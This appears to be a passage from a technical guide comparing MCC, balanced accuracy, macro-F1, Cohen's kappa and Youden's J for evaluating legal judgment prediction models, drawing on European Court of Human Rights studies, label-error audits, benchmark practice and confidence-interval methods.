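A model that always gives the same answer scores 50% on a balanced test set, so accuracy is enough to identify it. At the same accuracy, MCC is slightly higher for a model that favours one label, but most of the models hardly did. After the shift, 39 of the 40 values are within 0.012 of the lowest MCC possible at their accuracy, and the other, BERT on Article 11, is 0.036 above it.

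The narrow range does have a use, because it lets a reader convert the accuracies in older papers into MCCs without rerunning anything. The well-known 2016 study of the court, which also used balanced cases, had an accuracy of 84% on Article 6, which corresponds to an MCC between 0.68 and 0.72. (Steging and colleagues point out that its model read parts of the judgment written after the decision, so it was identifying outcomes, not forecasting them.)

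Balancing the classes also makes it easier to compare results across datasets. On Article 3, the SVM's accuracy was 80.1% on an older collection of Strasbourg cases and 64.5% on the newer one. Violations made up half of each collection, so the drop can't be due to a difference in class balance.

No model was consistently best. Naive Bayes was best on five articles, the SVM on three, and the random forest on Article 11 and on all articles combined. BERT was never best. The highest MCC was 0.61, for the SVM on Article 13, and the lowest was 0.22, for the random forest on Article 3.

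Researchers still balance their test sets. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), for example, uses 1,000 Article 6 decisions, half of them violations. It examines whether a model gives weight to the same facts as the court, which no score based on outcomes alone can measure. The researchers coded 45 yes-or-no features of each decision, such as delay or problems with counsel, and compared the weights that fit the court's decisions with those that fit the answers of ten language models. The similarity ranged from −0.21 for GPT-5.4-nano to 0.84 for GPT-5.4-mini, on a scale from −1 to 1. A model could often agree with the court for different reasons.

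### Test sets with the court's own mix

Another experiment by Steging and colleagues provides evidence that MCC and accuracy can disagree. They built an "ensemble" of nine specialist models, each trained on one article, which answered "violation" if any of the models did. Each model also had to classify cases about articles it was not trained on, and a single wrong "violation" decided the ensemble's answer. They therefore built an improved version by adding cases from other articles, labeled "non-violation", to each model's training set.

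About 91% of the test cases were violations.

| | Accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|
| Always "violation" | 91.4% | undefined |
| Improved ensemble, naive Bayes | 91.2% | 0.05 |
| Improved ensemble, SVM | 89.9% | 0.32 |

The naive Bayes ensemble predicted "violation" in 99.5% of cases. That share and its accuracy imply that it correctly classified only about 30 of some 1,760 non-violations, while the SVM ensemble correctly classified 622. Yet the accuracy of naive Bayes is 1.3 points higher. Steging and colleagues use this result to argue for MCC, and it supports their argument much better than the misprinted table does. The SVM ensemble also did poorly, predicting a violation in 65% of the non-violations. A single SVM trained on all the articles together did slightly better, with an MCC of 0.37.

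Quemy had already reported both measures on unbalanced data in 2018. He tried 13 standard methods on 11 articles, including some from the protocols to the Convention, and listed the best accuracy and the best MCC for each article. The best accuracies for Articles 13 and 10 were nearly equal, at 94.5% and 93.9%, but the best MCCs were 0.58 and 0.84. Always predicting "violation" would be right in 91% of the Article 13 cases and 75% of the Article 10 cases, so the best accuracy was only about 3 percentage points above that baseline for Article 13, compared with 19 for Article 10.

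Quemy's MCCs average 0.79, far above those of Steging and colleagues. His models used the whole judgment except the conclusion, so their input included the court's legal reasoning. Text that reveals the outcome raises MCC just as it raises accuracy.

MCC's dependence on prevalence also makes scores from balanced and natural test sets hard to compare. On balanced Article 6 cases, the SVM that read only the facts had an MCC of 0.55, so it labelled roughly 77% of each class correctly. On a docket with the natural share of violations for that article, 87.5%, the same two rates would give

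MCC = 0.55 × √[(0.875 × 0.125) / (0.705 × 0.295)] = 0.40

where 0.705 is the share of cases that the model would label "violation". Steging and colleagues also tested models on one year of Article 6 cases at a time, balancing only the training cases. Over the years 2000 to 2022, the SVM's average was 0.35 whether it had trained on earlier cases or on a random selection from other years. Most of the fall from 0.55 therefore probably comes from the label mix, not from the difficulty of predicting later cases from earlier ones.

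Language models also fall back on a default label in Strasbourg cases. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of these cases, lists a bias towards predicting a violation among the models' recurring failures. Its researchers consider other failures more serious, including shallow analysis of whether an interference was proportionate and reliance on domestic courts' findings, sometimes ones that a higher court had overturned. Those failures would affect MCC only when they led to a wrong label.

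### Labels that an appeal might have changed

An MCC is only as meaningful as the labels used to compute it. In *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law*, Steging and Zbiegień (2025) ask what the true label of a Strasbourg case is when a higher panel might have decided it differently. A Chamber of seven judges hears most cases, and a few go on to the Grand Chamber, whose 17 judges have the final say. Steging and Zbiegień treat Grand Chamber decisions as true labels and all Chamber decisions as uncertain.

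They trained a Longformer, a neural network that can read 4,096 tokens at once, on the facts of Article 6 cases decided before 2015. The court had found a violation in 87.48% of the Chamber cases from that period. The researchers made seven balanced versions of the training data, each with a different selection of violation cases, but did not balance the test data. The test data contained 871 Chamber cases from 2015 onwards, 69.80% of them with violations, and 34 Grand Chamber cases, 16 of them with violations.

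They compared nine ways of handling the Chamber cases in training. The table shows six of them, with the standard deviation over the seven versions in brackets.

| Chamber cases in training | MCC on 871 Chamber cases | MCC on 34 Grand Chamber cases |
|---|---|---|
| Kept with the Chamber's label | 0.14 (0.03) | −0.05 (0.06) |
| Each judge's vote as a separate label | 0.16 (0.04) | −0.06 (0.15) |
| Kept only if unanimous | 0.15 (0.04) | 0.01 (0.13) |
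| Given the label of the most similar Grand Chamber case | 0.09 (0.07) | 0.05 (0.11) |
| Left out | 0.00 (0.03) | 0.19 (0.20) |
| Left out, with Grand Chamber cases reweighted to resemble them | 0.01 (0.07) | 0.23 (0.17) |

With the usual labels, the mean MCC on later Chamber cases was 0.14. A model that answered "violation" 60% of the time would get that score if it labelled about 65% of the violations and 51% of the non-violations correctly. Its accuracy would be about 60%, ten points below that of the constant rule. Models trained only on Grand Chamber cases had no measurable skill on Chamber cases, which is unsurprising because each balanced training set had only 116 cases.

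The results on Grand Chamber cases are too imprecise to rank the methods. One more correct answer out of 34 raises MCC by about 0.06. The best mean MCC, 0.23, corresponds to about 21 correct answers, compared with an average of 17 from coin tosses. Changing only the selection of training cases changed the score by about as much as the mean.

Steging and Zbiegień describe the Longformer's score of 0.14 as in line with the 2023 experiments, whose mean scores they give as between 0.08 and 0.26. Those are BERT's averages for 1979–2022 and 2000–2022. For test years 2013 to 2022, which overlap more with theirs, BERT averaged between 0.28 and 0.34, depending on how many past years it trained on, and the SVM between 0.37 and 0.40. The Longformer did worse than these simpler models on roughly the same period, so its 0.14 is weak evidence of how predictable the court is. One likely reason for the gap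 is that the 2023 models were retrained for every test year on data that included the years just before it, while the Longformer's training data included nothing after 2014.

The choice of labels in training strongly affected individual predictions. For one Chamber case, the average predicted probability of a violation was 0.93 when a single judge's vote for a violation was enough to label a training case a violation, and 0.02 when the training set included only unanimous cases. The researchers found nothing unusual about the case that would explain the difference.

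Uncertain labels also lower the best score any model could reach. Suppose the Grand Chamber would have reversed one in ten of the 871 Chamber judgments, equally in both directions. A program that always gave the Grand Chamber's answer would then have an MCC of only 0.77 against the Chamber's labels. Nobody knows the reversal rate for cases that never reached the Grand Chamber, because parties and judges do not choose at random which cases go there.

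How much this objection matters depends on what the program is used for. A Chamber judgment that becomes final is binding, so the Chamber's decision is the outcome for an applicant who wants to know how a case is likely to end. The objection has more force if the program is meant to determine what the Convention requires.

### Labels that were wrong from the start

Some labels are wrong. Namazov and colleagues checked two datasets by Chalkidis and colleagues, from 2019 and 2021, and counted how many of the cases labelled "non-violation" ended with the court finding no violation.

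| Dataset | Labelled "non-violation" | Court actually found none |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, training | 3,549 | 652 (18%) |
| 2019, development | 690 | 109 (16%) |
| 2019, test | 1,024 | 382 (37%) |
| 2021, training | 762 | 726 (95%) |
| 2021, development | 148 | 147 (99%) |
| 2021, test | 135 | 132 (98%) |

Most of the errors in the 2019 data are inadmissible applications, which never got a ruling on their merits. Others are implicit violations, where the recorded conclusion doesn't contain the keywords that the dataset's builders searched for. For example, a conclusion that awards the applicant money for non-pecuniary damage implies a violation without using the word.

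Without these errors, the 2019 training set would not have the even split that *Neural Legal Judgment Prediction in English* reports. It contains only 652 genuine non-violations and some 3,500 violations, so about 84% of the properly decided cases were violations. Removing the mislabelled cases would also raise the share of violations in the test set from the reported 66% to about 84%, which is much closer to the shares in other Strasbourg collections.

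MCC does not detect errors of this kind. Suppose a program had learned only to recognise inadmissible applications, perhaps by their style, and answered "violation" to everything else. On the 2019 test set it would be marked right on all the violations and the 642 wrongly labelled cases, and wrong on all 382 genuine non-violations. Its accuracy would be about 87% and its MCC above 0.7, although it could not tell a violation from a non-violation in any case that the court had decided. The 2019 networks could have scored well by taking this shortcut, but the counts do not show whether they did.

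Namazov and colleagues then trained a version of LegalBERT on their own corrected and balanced data and reached an F1 of 0.77, with 0.76 on Article 6 and 0.83 on Article 8. If accuracy was about the same as F1, the overall MCC was at least about 0.54. A similar LegalBERT had reached an F1 of 0.88 on the 2019 data. Easy inadmissible cases could explain some of the difference, and so could the larger share of violations in the 2019 test set, which by itself raises F1 for "violation".

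The collection that Steging and colleagues used in 2023 may have the same problem to a lesser degree. It contains about 2,750 non-violations up to 2022, while Namazov and colleagues found only 1,573 in English up to the end of 2025. Namazov and colleagues' stricter rules for ambiguous cases may explain part of the gap. They did not check the 2023 collection, so it is unknown how many of its non-violations are mislabelled.

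## How do balanced accuracy, macro-F1 and Cohen's kappa compare with MCC?

Balanced accuracy, macro-F1 and Cohen's kappa all distinguish a model that tells cases apart from one that gives a default label, so the ability to detect default answers is no reason to prefer MCC. The table shows this for the models compared earlier on 14,910 Strasbourg cases. Model A always answers "violation", B almost always does, and C labels three quarters of each class correctly. The last row is for a program that answers "violation" at random in 82% of cases, the same share in which the court finds a violation.

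| | Balanced accuracy | Youden's J | Macro-F1 | Cohen's kappa | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | undefined |
| Model B | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Model C | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Random labels | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

The metrics can rank two models differently even when both have some skill, mainly because balanced accuracy, unlike the other metrics, does not account for how often a model is right when it predicts the rare label.

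### Balanced accuracy and Youden's J

Balanced accuracy is the plain average of the recall on each label, where recall is the share of cases with that label that the model gets right. With two labels,

balanced accuracy = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2

A rule that gives every case the same label has a recall of 1 on that label and 0 on the rest, so its balanced accuracy is always 1/n with n labels, which is 0.50 for two and 0.33 for three. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, describes balanced accuracy as the chance of a correct answer if one first picks a label at random and then a case with that label. It is also the accuracy the model would have on a docket with the same number of cases for each label, if its recalls stayed the same.

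Youden's J is the same measure on a different scale:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1 = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1

Youden's J, proposed in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests, runs from −1 to 1, and a constant rule scores 0. J is the same as informedness, which is multiplied by a square root to give MCC. J rises with balanced accuracy, so the two always rank models in the same order.

Opitz checked the common metrics against five properties, and balanced accuracy (under the name macro recall) had all of them. One property is that an extra mistake never raises the score. Kappa lacks this property, and MCC lacks it only when there are three or more labels.

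### Recall for every label

An average can hide a label on which the model fails, so the plainest safeguard is to print the recalls themselves. The program that sorted 100 applications into three outcomes, the earlier example of multi-class MCC, has these:

| Court's outcome | Cases | Program's recall | Recall of always "denied" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granted | 25 | 56% | 0% |
| Partly granted | 15 | 27% | 0% |
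| Denied | 60 | 88% | 100% |
| Balanced accuracy | | 57% | 33% |

A rule that always gives the same answer is obvious in a table of recall for each label, without a formula or a convention for undefined values. The table also has to include the number of cases per label, because a single answer changes recall by 14 percentage points on a label with only seven cases, such as "closed" in the Ukrainian test.

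Opitz recommends reporting the recall for each label when there are few labels, because a reader can use the recalls to estimate precision on a docket with a different mix of outcomes. On the docket above, 40% of model C's "no violation" predictions are correct. Under Article 14, where the court finds no violation in about 53% of cases, 77% would be correct if the model's recalls stayed at 75%.

### Macro-F1

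Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each label. With two labels,

macro-F1 = (F1 for "violation" + F1 for "no violation") / 2

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each label, which for model C is (0.83 + 0.53) / 2, or 0.68. A model needs both high recall and high precision on every label to score well. A model that always gives the same answer and is right in a share p of cases scores p / (1 + p). On the Strasbourg docket, that is 0.45 for always answering "violation" and 0.16 for always answering "no violation".

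Macro-F1 has no fixed value for a model without skill. The random program in the table scores 0.50, slightly more than model B, although B's answers carry a little information and the random ones carry none. Opitz explains that macro-F1 favours models that use each label about as often as it occurs. A paper that reports a macro-F1 of 0.50 should therefore also give the scores of simple baselines on the same cases.

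Some papers use the name macro-F1 for a different formula, the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall. On the Strasbourg docket, this version gives model B 0.55 instead of 0.49 and model C 0.71 instead of 0.68. On other data, the two formulas can differ by as much as 0.5. Opitz cites a team in a language-processing competition that developed its system without knowing that the organisers used the other formula. In a sample of 42 overview papers from such competitions, only 24% gave a formula for their metric.

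### Cohen's kappa

Kappa compares the model's accuracy with the accuracy expected if it dealt out the same labels at random:

kappa = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

Chance agreement in Cohen's kappa is Σ p_k q_k, as in the multi-class MCC. Model C's kappa is (0.750 − 0.600) / (1 − 0.600), or 0.38. Model A's accuracy equals chance agreement, so its kappa is 0. No convention is needed to define it, because the denominator is 0.18, not zero.

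With two labels, kappa and MCC are closely related. Both divide the true positives in excess of chance (TP/N − pq) by a mean of p(1 − q) and q(1 − p). Kappa uses the ordinary average, while MCC uses the geometric mean, the square root of their product. A geometric mean is never larger than an ordinary average, so kappa is never further from zero than MCC. The two are equal when the model answers "violation" exactly as often as the court does. Kappa therefore penalises a model more than MCC does for using a label too often or too rarely.

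Delgado and Tibau (2019), in *Why Cohen's Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification*, found situations with unbalanced data in which kappa gives the worse classifier the higher score and MCC does not. *We Need to Talk About Classification Evaluation Metrics in NLP* (2024) objects that kappa measures agreement between two annotators, neither of whom is the authority. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, go further and argue that correcting for chance is irrelevant when the true labels are known. This argument is unconvincing because the court's decisions on the Strasbourg docket are known, and model A still gets 82% of them right without using the text of any case.

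For most legal test sets, the choice between kappa and MCC will matter little. The main risk is comparing a kappa from one paper with an MCC from another, since the kappa will usually be lower for the same predictions.

### A pair that balanced accuracy and MCC rank differently

Suppose a model D labels the same Strasbourg cases. It recognises 97% of the violations but only 45% of the non-violations.

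| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on violations | 75% | 97% |
| Recall on non-violations | 75% | 45% |
| "Violation" answers that are right | 93% | 89% |
| "No violation" answers | 5,103 | 1,603 |
| "No violation" answers that are right | 2,063 (40%) | 1,238 (77%) |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| MCC | 0.41 | 0.53 |

C has the highest balanced accuracy, and D has the highest MCC. D's recall is 30 points lower than C's on non-violations and 22 points higher on violations, so its balanced accuracy is lower. But violations are much more common, so D gets 825 more non-violations wrong than C and 2,675 more violations right. Balanced accuracy gives one non-violation the same weight as 4.4 violations.

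The disagreement comes from precision on the rare label. MCC squared is informedness times markedness, which for C is 0.50 × 0.33 and for D 0.42 × 0.66. D's informedness is a little lower, but its markedness is twice as high. Nearly all of that increase is in the "no violation" answers, of which 77% are right instead of 40%. (Precision on "violation" barely differs between the two models.)

The better model depends on how the answers will be used. C suits a researcher who wants to collect as many non-violations as possible and will read every candidate, because it finds three quarters of the non-violations. D suits someone who will accept each "no violation" label without checking. D scores higher here on MCC, macro-F1 and kappa. MCC's advantage over macro-F1 is a fixed zero for uninformative answers, and its advantage over kappa is small.

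According to Chicco and colleagues, the model with the lower J has the higher MCC only when its predictions are more one-sided and its J is not too much lower. D predicts "violation" in 89% of cases and C in 66%. At 89%, D would have the higher MCC as long as its J stayed above 0.33.

Chicco and colleagues also construct an extreme example in which they call balanced accuracy misleading. It has 100,000 positive cases and 10 negative ones. The classifier recognises 90,000 of the positives and 9 of the negatives, so its balanced accuracy is 0.90. Its MCC is 0.03, because only 9 of the 10,009 cases it labels negative are negative. Balanced accuracy does mislead a reader who wants to rely on the negative labels, but it correctly shows that the classifier recognises nine tenths of each class.

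### The argument for balanced accuracy

Collot and colleagues want to choose a "judge", a classifier that labels chatbot responses so that developers can compare how often different chatbots misbehave. The correctness of any single label matters little here, because the aim is to estimate a rate, as when a legal scholar compares the share of violations across states or years.

If the true share is x, the earlier formula for a program's share of "violation" answers gives the share that the judge reports:

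y = (1 − specificity) + J × x

The difference between two groups' reported shares is J times the difference between their true shares. Suppose the court found violations in 90% of one state's judgments and 70% of another's, a gap of 20 points. Model C would report 70% and 60%, a gap of 10 points. Model D would report 93% and 84%, a gap of 8.4 points. Model C preserves more of the true gap and also has the higher balanced accuracy.

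They tested the argument in 100,000 simulated scenarios. Each had three judges with randomly drawn sensitivity and specificity, and five chatbots that misbehaved in 1% to 50% of their responses. They used each metric to pick one judge from its results on a set of labelled examples, then checked whether that judge was the best of the three at ranking the chatbots correctly. It was the best in 75.2% of scenarios with balanced accuracy, 70.7% with macro-F1, 67.5% with accuracy and 61.7% with F1. They did not test MCC. The simulated judges were also unrealistic, because drawing both rates at random makes half of them worse than guessing.

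Their derivation also leaves out sampling noise. A reported share based on n cases has a standard error of √[y(1 − y)/n], which is small if the judge gives nearly every case the same label. Suppose a researcher draws n cases from each of two groups whose true shares are both close to p, and the judge gives the label to a share q of them. The expected gap between the reported shares, divided by its standard error, is about

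J × (true gap) / √[2q(1 − q)/n] = MCC × (true gap) × √[n / (2p(1 − p))]

The right-hand side follows from the formula MCC = J × √[p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q))], and only its MCC term varies between judges. The best judge for detecting a small difference in a limited sample is therefore the one with the highest MCC at that prevalence, even if another has a higher J.

Models C and D illustrate this. With a random sample of 100 judgments from each of the two states above, C would fail to put the states in the right order about 8% of the time and D about 4%. C does worse despite its wider gap between the states because its reported shares vary more from sample to sample.

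In an example from Collot and colleagues, two judges label 1,000 responses, of which 200 are bad. Judge A catches 50 of the bad responses with 20 false alarms, and judge B catches 40 with none. Balanced accuracy is 0.61 for A and 0.60 for B, and Collot and colleagues conclude that A is better and that accuracy is wrong to rank B higher. MCC also ranks B higher, at 0.41 to 0.35 for A. Kappa, like balanced accuracy, is slightly higher for A, at 0.30 to 0.29, because B uses the label "bad" much too rarely.

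J still has the advantage that it doesn't depend on the mix of labels in the test set, whereas an MCC computed on a test set with an unusual mix may rank the judges wrongly for the data they will be used on. The whole approach also assumes that a judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in every group, which Collot and colleagues list as a limitation. This assumption is doubtful for court decisions, since a classifier that has learned to associate certain states with violations will make different errors for different states.

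### The argument for MCC

Chicco and colleagues recommend MCC by default when both classes matter equally and precision matters as much as recall. Their main reason is that, as explained earlier, a high MCC requires high recall and high precision on both labels. A high balanced accuracy guarantees high recall on both labels but high precision on only one. Model D's advantage over C is in precision, which balanced accuracy does not measure.

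They also prefer J for comparing classifiers tested on different datasets and for measuring how far a classifier is from guessing. They illustrate the second use with an exam of yes-or-no questions, in which three students copy 25%, 50% and 75% of the answers and guess the rest at random. J equals the share each student copied, whatever the proportion of questions with the answer "yes", while MCC can be higher or lower.

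The two papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. J measures how differently a model treats violations and non-violations, regardless of how common each is on the docket. MCC measures how closely the model's labels match the court's on one docket, taking into account both the cases it misses and how unreliable its labels are. A lawyer who receives a single label needs to know the precision for that label, which is how often labels of that kind are right. J is more useful to a scholar comparing two courts through thousands of labels.

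The best of four classifiers also depended on the metric when Chicco and colleagues tested them on the colon cancer data mentioned earlier. The decision tree had the highest MCC (0.45) and naive Bayes the highest balanced accuracy (0.72), although all four MCCs were between 0.41 and 0.45.

### What legal benchmarks report

*LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023), the best-known legal benchmark, has 162 tasks, 112 of them with two labels. It scores the classification tasks by balanced accuracy because some have "significant label imbalances", and uses F1 for a few tasks in which one case can have several labels.

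Balanced accuracy makes their results easier to interpret. In one group of tasks, models answer yes or no to whether a set of facts raises a given legal issue, and a model that gives the same answer every time scores 50%. Six of the 20 models averaged between 50% and 52% on these tasks, which suggests that they were guessing or giving a default answer. Vicuna-7B averaged 3.9%, probably because the grading required an exact match and most of its answers were not in a recognised form. A model that always gave a valid label would be unlikely to score so low unless it reversed the labels.

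Not all later users of LegalBench have kept balanced accuracy. The current Vals AI leaderboard, updated in October 2026, has a column headed "Accuracy", and Vals AI's *Methodology* explains accuracy only as the correctness of a model's outputs. Neither page mentions balanced accuracy. If the column shows plain accuracy, a model that always gives the most common answer can score well above 50% on the uneven tasks, and the top score of 88.56% is not comparable with the 2023 results. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) scores the LegalBench classification tasks by the plain share of correct answers. Wizwand's *Legal Reasoning on LegalBench*, a third-party tracker, still lists results from January 2026 in balanced accuracy, with a top score of 79.3% for versions of Llama 3.1 70B and for SaulLM.

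Other legal studies use macro averages. *AR-BENCH* (2026), which tests whether models can find errors in Chinese judgments, reports accuracy together with macro-averaged precision, recall and F1 because its categories are uneven. *Automating Legal Interpretation with LLMs* (2025) uses the same four measures so that every legal concept has equal weight. The choice of average can change the reported result considerably. The 2024 paper on *Athena*, a system that predicts the charge in Chinese criminal cases, reports a gap of about 10% to 15% between balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the charges) and accuracy weighted by the number of cases.

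Uneven labels are a reason to avoid relying on accuracy alone, but not a reason to choose one alternative over another. LegalBench uses balanced accuracy because of uneven labels, and *AR-BENCH* uses macro-F1 for the same reason. Opitz found that the competition papers also gave "the labels are imbalanced" as the reason for several different metrics. About 74% of the 42 papers gave no argument for their choice of metric or only appealed to custom.

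*Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025) gives a more specific reason. It has models identify the types of argument in court decisions, most of which are rare, and averages the F1 for "present" and "absent" to penalise models that find an argument too often, since this would distort later statistics about how judges reason. Collot and colleagues would recommend balanced accuracy for a purpose close to this one. The study also reports precision and recall for both labels, so readers can calculate J from the two recalls, markedness from the two precisions, and MCC from J and markedness.

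## When does MCC itself mislead?

MCC can mislead when a reader compares scores from courts with different shares of violations, when the test set is small, or when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. Neither MCC nor any other score calculated from the confusion matrix can detect that the text of a decision gives away the outcome.

### The same program on different dockets

As explained earlier, MCC varies with prevalence even if sensitivity and specificity stay fixed. The effect is large for a program with a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.90:

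| Prevalence | Cases labelled positive | Positive labels that are right | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 90% | 0.80 |
| 5% | 14% | 32% | 0.50 |
| 1% | 11% | 8% | 0.26 |

MCC depends on the proportion of violations, which differs widely between countries at the Strasbourg court. In 2025, the court found a violation in 10 of its 20 judgments concerning France and in 153 of its 156 concerning Russia. Model C, which labels 75% of each class correctly, would have an MCC of 0.50 on the French judgments and 0.16 on the Russian ones. A reader might conclude that the model classifies French cases better, but its rates for the two classes are the same for both countries.

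Comparing MCC across two periods of one court can also mislead. In the data of Steging and Zbiegień, violations made up 87% of Article 6 cases before 2015 and 70% afterwards. Model C's MCC would rise from 0.36 to 0.47 between the two periods, which could be mistaken for an improvement in the model.

The remedy is to recompute both MCCs at one common prevalence, using each study's sensitivity and specificity. Opitz describes a version of this called prevalence calibration, which rescales the confusion matrix so that every true label is equally common. With two labels, kappa then equals Youden's J, but MCC still depends on how unevenly the program's answers are split between the labels.

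Calibration can also reverse a ranking. Model D has a higher MCC than model C on the real docket (0.53 against 0.41), but would have a slightly lower one on an evenly split docket (0.49 against 0.50). Calibrated scores are therefore useful for comparing studies but poor for choosing a model for one court.

### Rare classes

*On the performance of Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) for imbalanced dataset* (Zhu, 2020) argues that MCC deteriorates seriously when the classes differ greatly in size and is unsuitable for such data. The usual reply is that the low value is correct. At a prevalence of 1%, 92% of the positive labels in the table above are wrong, and a lawyer relying on them would want a low score as a warning.

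Defenders of MCC count its dependence on prevalence as an advantage. *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC* compares MCC with the area under the ROC curve, which plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every cut-off. The same sensitivity and specificity can give very different MCCs depending on prevalence, and the paper argues that this is a reason to distrust the ROC curve, which does not show the difference.

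The reply is convincing if someone will act on the labels. It is weaker if the question is whether the program can distinguish the two kinds of case, and it does not cover using MCC to choose a cut-off. Holzmann and Klar (2024) tested that use in *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems*. They simulated 100,000 cases from two overlapping groups and reduced the share of positive cases from 30% to 1%, while keeping the groups equally easy to separate. At each share, they picked the cut-off with the highest MCC.

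| Share of positive cases | Positives found | Negatives recognised | Evidence needed for a positive label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 77% | 90% | 1.7 |
| 10% | 58% | 96% | 5.0 |
| 5% | 51% | 98% | 6.9 |
| 2.5% | 40% | 99% | 12.5 |
| 1% | 32% | 99% | 19.7 |

The last column is a likelihood ratio. In the bottom row, a case gets a positive label only if its features are about 20 times as likely among positive cases as among negative ones. The cut-off that maximises MCC therefore misses most cases in the rare class. Holzmann and Klar show that kappa and the F-score have the same tendency.

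If court decisions behaved like these simulated cases, a program tuned by MCC would find a smaller share of the non-violations under Article 13, where they are rare, than under Article 14, where they are common. This would happen even if the texts under both articles were equally clear.

Holzmann and Klar propose a modified MCC with a setting that limits how much evidence can be required for a positive label. With one setting, the program still found 70% of the positives when they made up 1% of cases. By their figures, though, only about 9% of its positive labels would be right, compared with about a third under the ordinary MCC. Which result is better depends on how serious a false alarm is.

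### Added mistakes can raise the score

With three or more labels, MCC can go up when a program makes more mistakes. Opitz gives an example in which extra errors raise MCC from 0 to 0.07 and kappa from 0 to 0.02.

A small court example makes the mechanism visible. A program labels 100 applications, of which 90 were denied and 10 granted:

| | Program: denied | Program: partly granted |
|---|---|---|
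| Court: denied | 81 | 9 |
| Court: granted | 9 | 1 |

The program's accuracy is 0.81. The accuracy expected from chance is also 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81, so the MCC is 0. If the test set gains ten more granted applications and the program wrongly labels them all "partly granted", its accuracy falls to 81 / 110 = 0.74. The accuracy expected from chance falls further, to 0.67, so the MCC rises to 0.225.

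The increase makes sense. In the first set, the program's "denied" answers were right exactly as often as expected by chance. In the larger set they are right 90% of the time, while only 82% of the applications were denied. The ten new cases show that the program separates granted applications from denied ones, although it gives the granted ones the wrong label. Still, anyone who assumes that a wrong answer can never raise the score will misread it, so a paper that uses the multi-class MCC should print the confusion matrix.

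### How uncertain is one MCC?

The cases in a test set are a sample, and a different sample would give a different MCC. *Asymptotic Properties of Matthews Correlation Coefficient* (Itaya, Tamura and colleagues, 2024) gives two ways to calculate a 95% confidence interval for MCC. Both start from the delta method, which calculates how much MCC changes with a small change in each cell of the confusion matrix.

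Take the first confusion matrix in this subject's usual form, 100 human rights cases with 72 true positives, 8 false negatives, 10 false positives and 10 true negatives. Its MCC is 0.416. With the cells written as shares of all cases, the slope for true positives is

TN / √(product of the four totals) − (MCC / 2) × (1/q + 1/p)

where p is the share of true violations and q the share of cases labelled "violation". That gives 0.10 / 0.154 − 0.208 × (1/0.82 + 1/0.80) = 0.14. The other three slopes follow in the same way.

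| Cell | Share | Slope | Share × slope² |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| False negatives | 0.08 | −2.07 | 0.34 |
| False positives | 0.10 | −1.82 | 0.33 |
| True negatives | 0.10 | 2.49 | 0.62 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 1.30 |

The standard error of the MCC is √(1.30 / 100) = 0.114. Almost half of the variance comes from the ten true negatives, and the 72 true positives contribute about 1%. A larger test set therefore reduces the standard error most if it contains more non-violations.

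The simple interval is 0.416 ± 1.96 × 0.114, or 0.19 to 0.64. The better method first applies Fisher's z transformation, because MCC cannot exceed 1 and its sampling distribution is lopsided:

z = ½ ln[(1 + MCC) / (1 − MCC)] = 0.443

The standard error of z is 0.114 / (1 − 0.416²) = 0.138, so z lies between 0.173 and 0.714. Converting back gives an interval for MCC of 0.17 to 0.61. A program with an MCC of 0.42 on 100 cases could therefore be nearly useless or fairly good. Model C's 0.41 comes from 14,910 cases, so its interval is only 0.39 to 0.42.

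Itaya and colleagues tested the simple and Fisher confidence intervals for MCC on a million simulated samples in each of many settings. With 50 cases, 10% of them positive, and a true MCC of 0.8, the simple interval contained the true value 86% of the time and the Fisher interval 94% of the time. With about 500 cases or more, both contained it close to 95% of the time.

A common shortcut did much worse. It uses the textbook standard error of z, 1/√(n − 3), which holds for two normally distributed variables but not for yes-or-no labels. With 100 cases in the same setting, its intervals contained the true value only 58% of the time. For the 100 human rights cases, it would give an interval of 0.24 to 0.57, which is too narrow.

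Tamura and colleagues extend the method to three or more labels. In the earlier example of 100 applications that were granted, partly granted or denied, the MCC of 0.45 has a Fisher interval of 0.28 to 0.59.

Comparing two programs requires a confidence interval for the difference between their MCCs, because both programs usually label the same cases and tend to fail on the same ones. Itaya and colleagues tested a published claim that a new program was better at finding enhancers, which are stretches of DNA that regulate genes. On 400 sequences, its MCC was 0.514, against 0.48, 0.496 and 0.46 for three older programs. The published figures did not show how far the programs' errors overlapped, so they tried every possible overlap. For almost all of them, the interval included zero. Many legal test sets have fewer than 400 cases, and a lead of 0.03 on one of them does not show that a program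 is better.

### When a cell is nearly empty

The formulas for these intervals fail when the rare class has only a few cases. Suppose a test set contains 200 judgments against one state, and only four found no violation. A program labels 194 of the 196 violations correctly.

| Non-violations recognised | Accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 97.0% | −0.01 |
| 1 of 4 | 97.5% | 0.28 |
| 2 of 4 | 98.0% | 0.49 |
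| 3 of 4 | 98.5% | 0.66 |
| 4 of 4 | 99.0% | 0.81 |

Whether the program looks worthless or excellent by MCC depends on four judgments. The number of cases in the smaller class matters more than the total, so readers can't see this problem if a paper reports only "200 judgments".

Confidence intervals also fail when the score is perfect. If a program labels all 30 cases in a small test set correctly, the simple method gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 1 to 1, as if there were no uncertainty. Fisher's z is infinite, so the Fisher interval cannot be calculated. In the simulations with 50 cases and a true MCC of 0.8, this and similar failures affected 11% of samples, and Itaya and colleagues left those samples out of their coverage figures.

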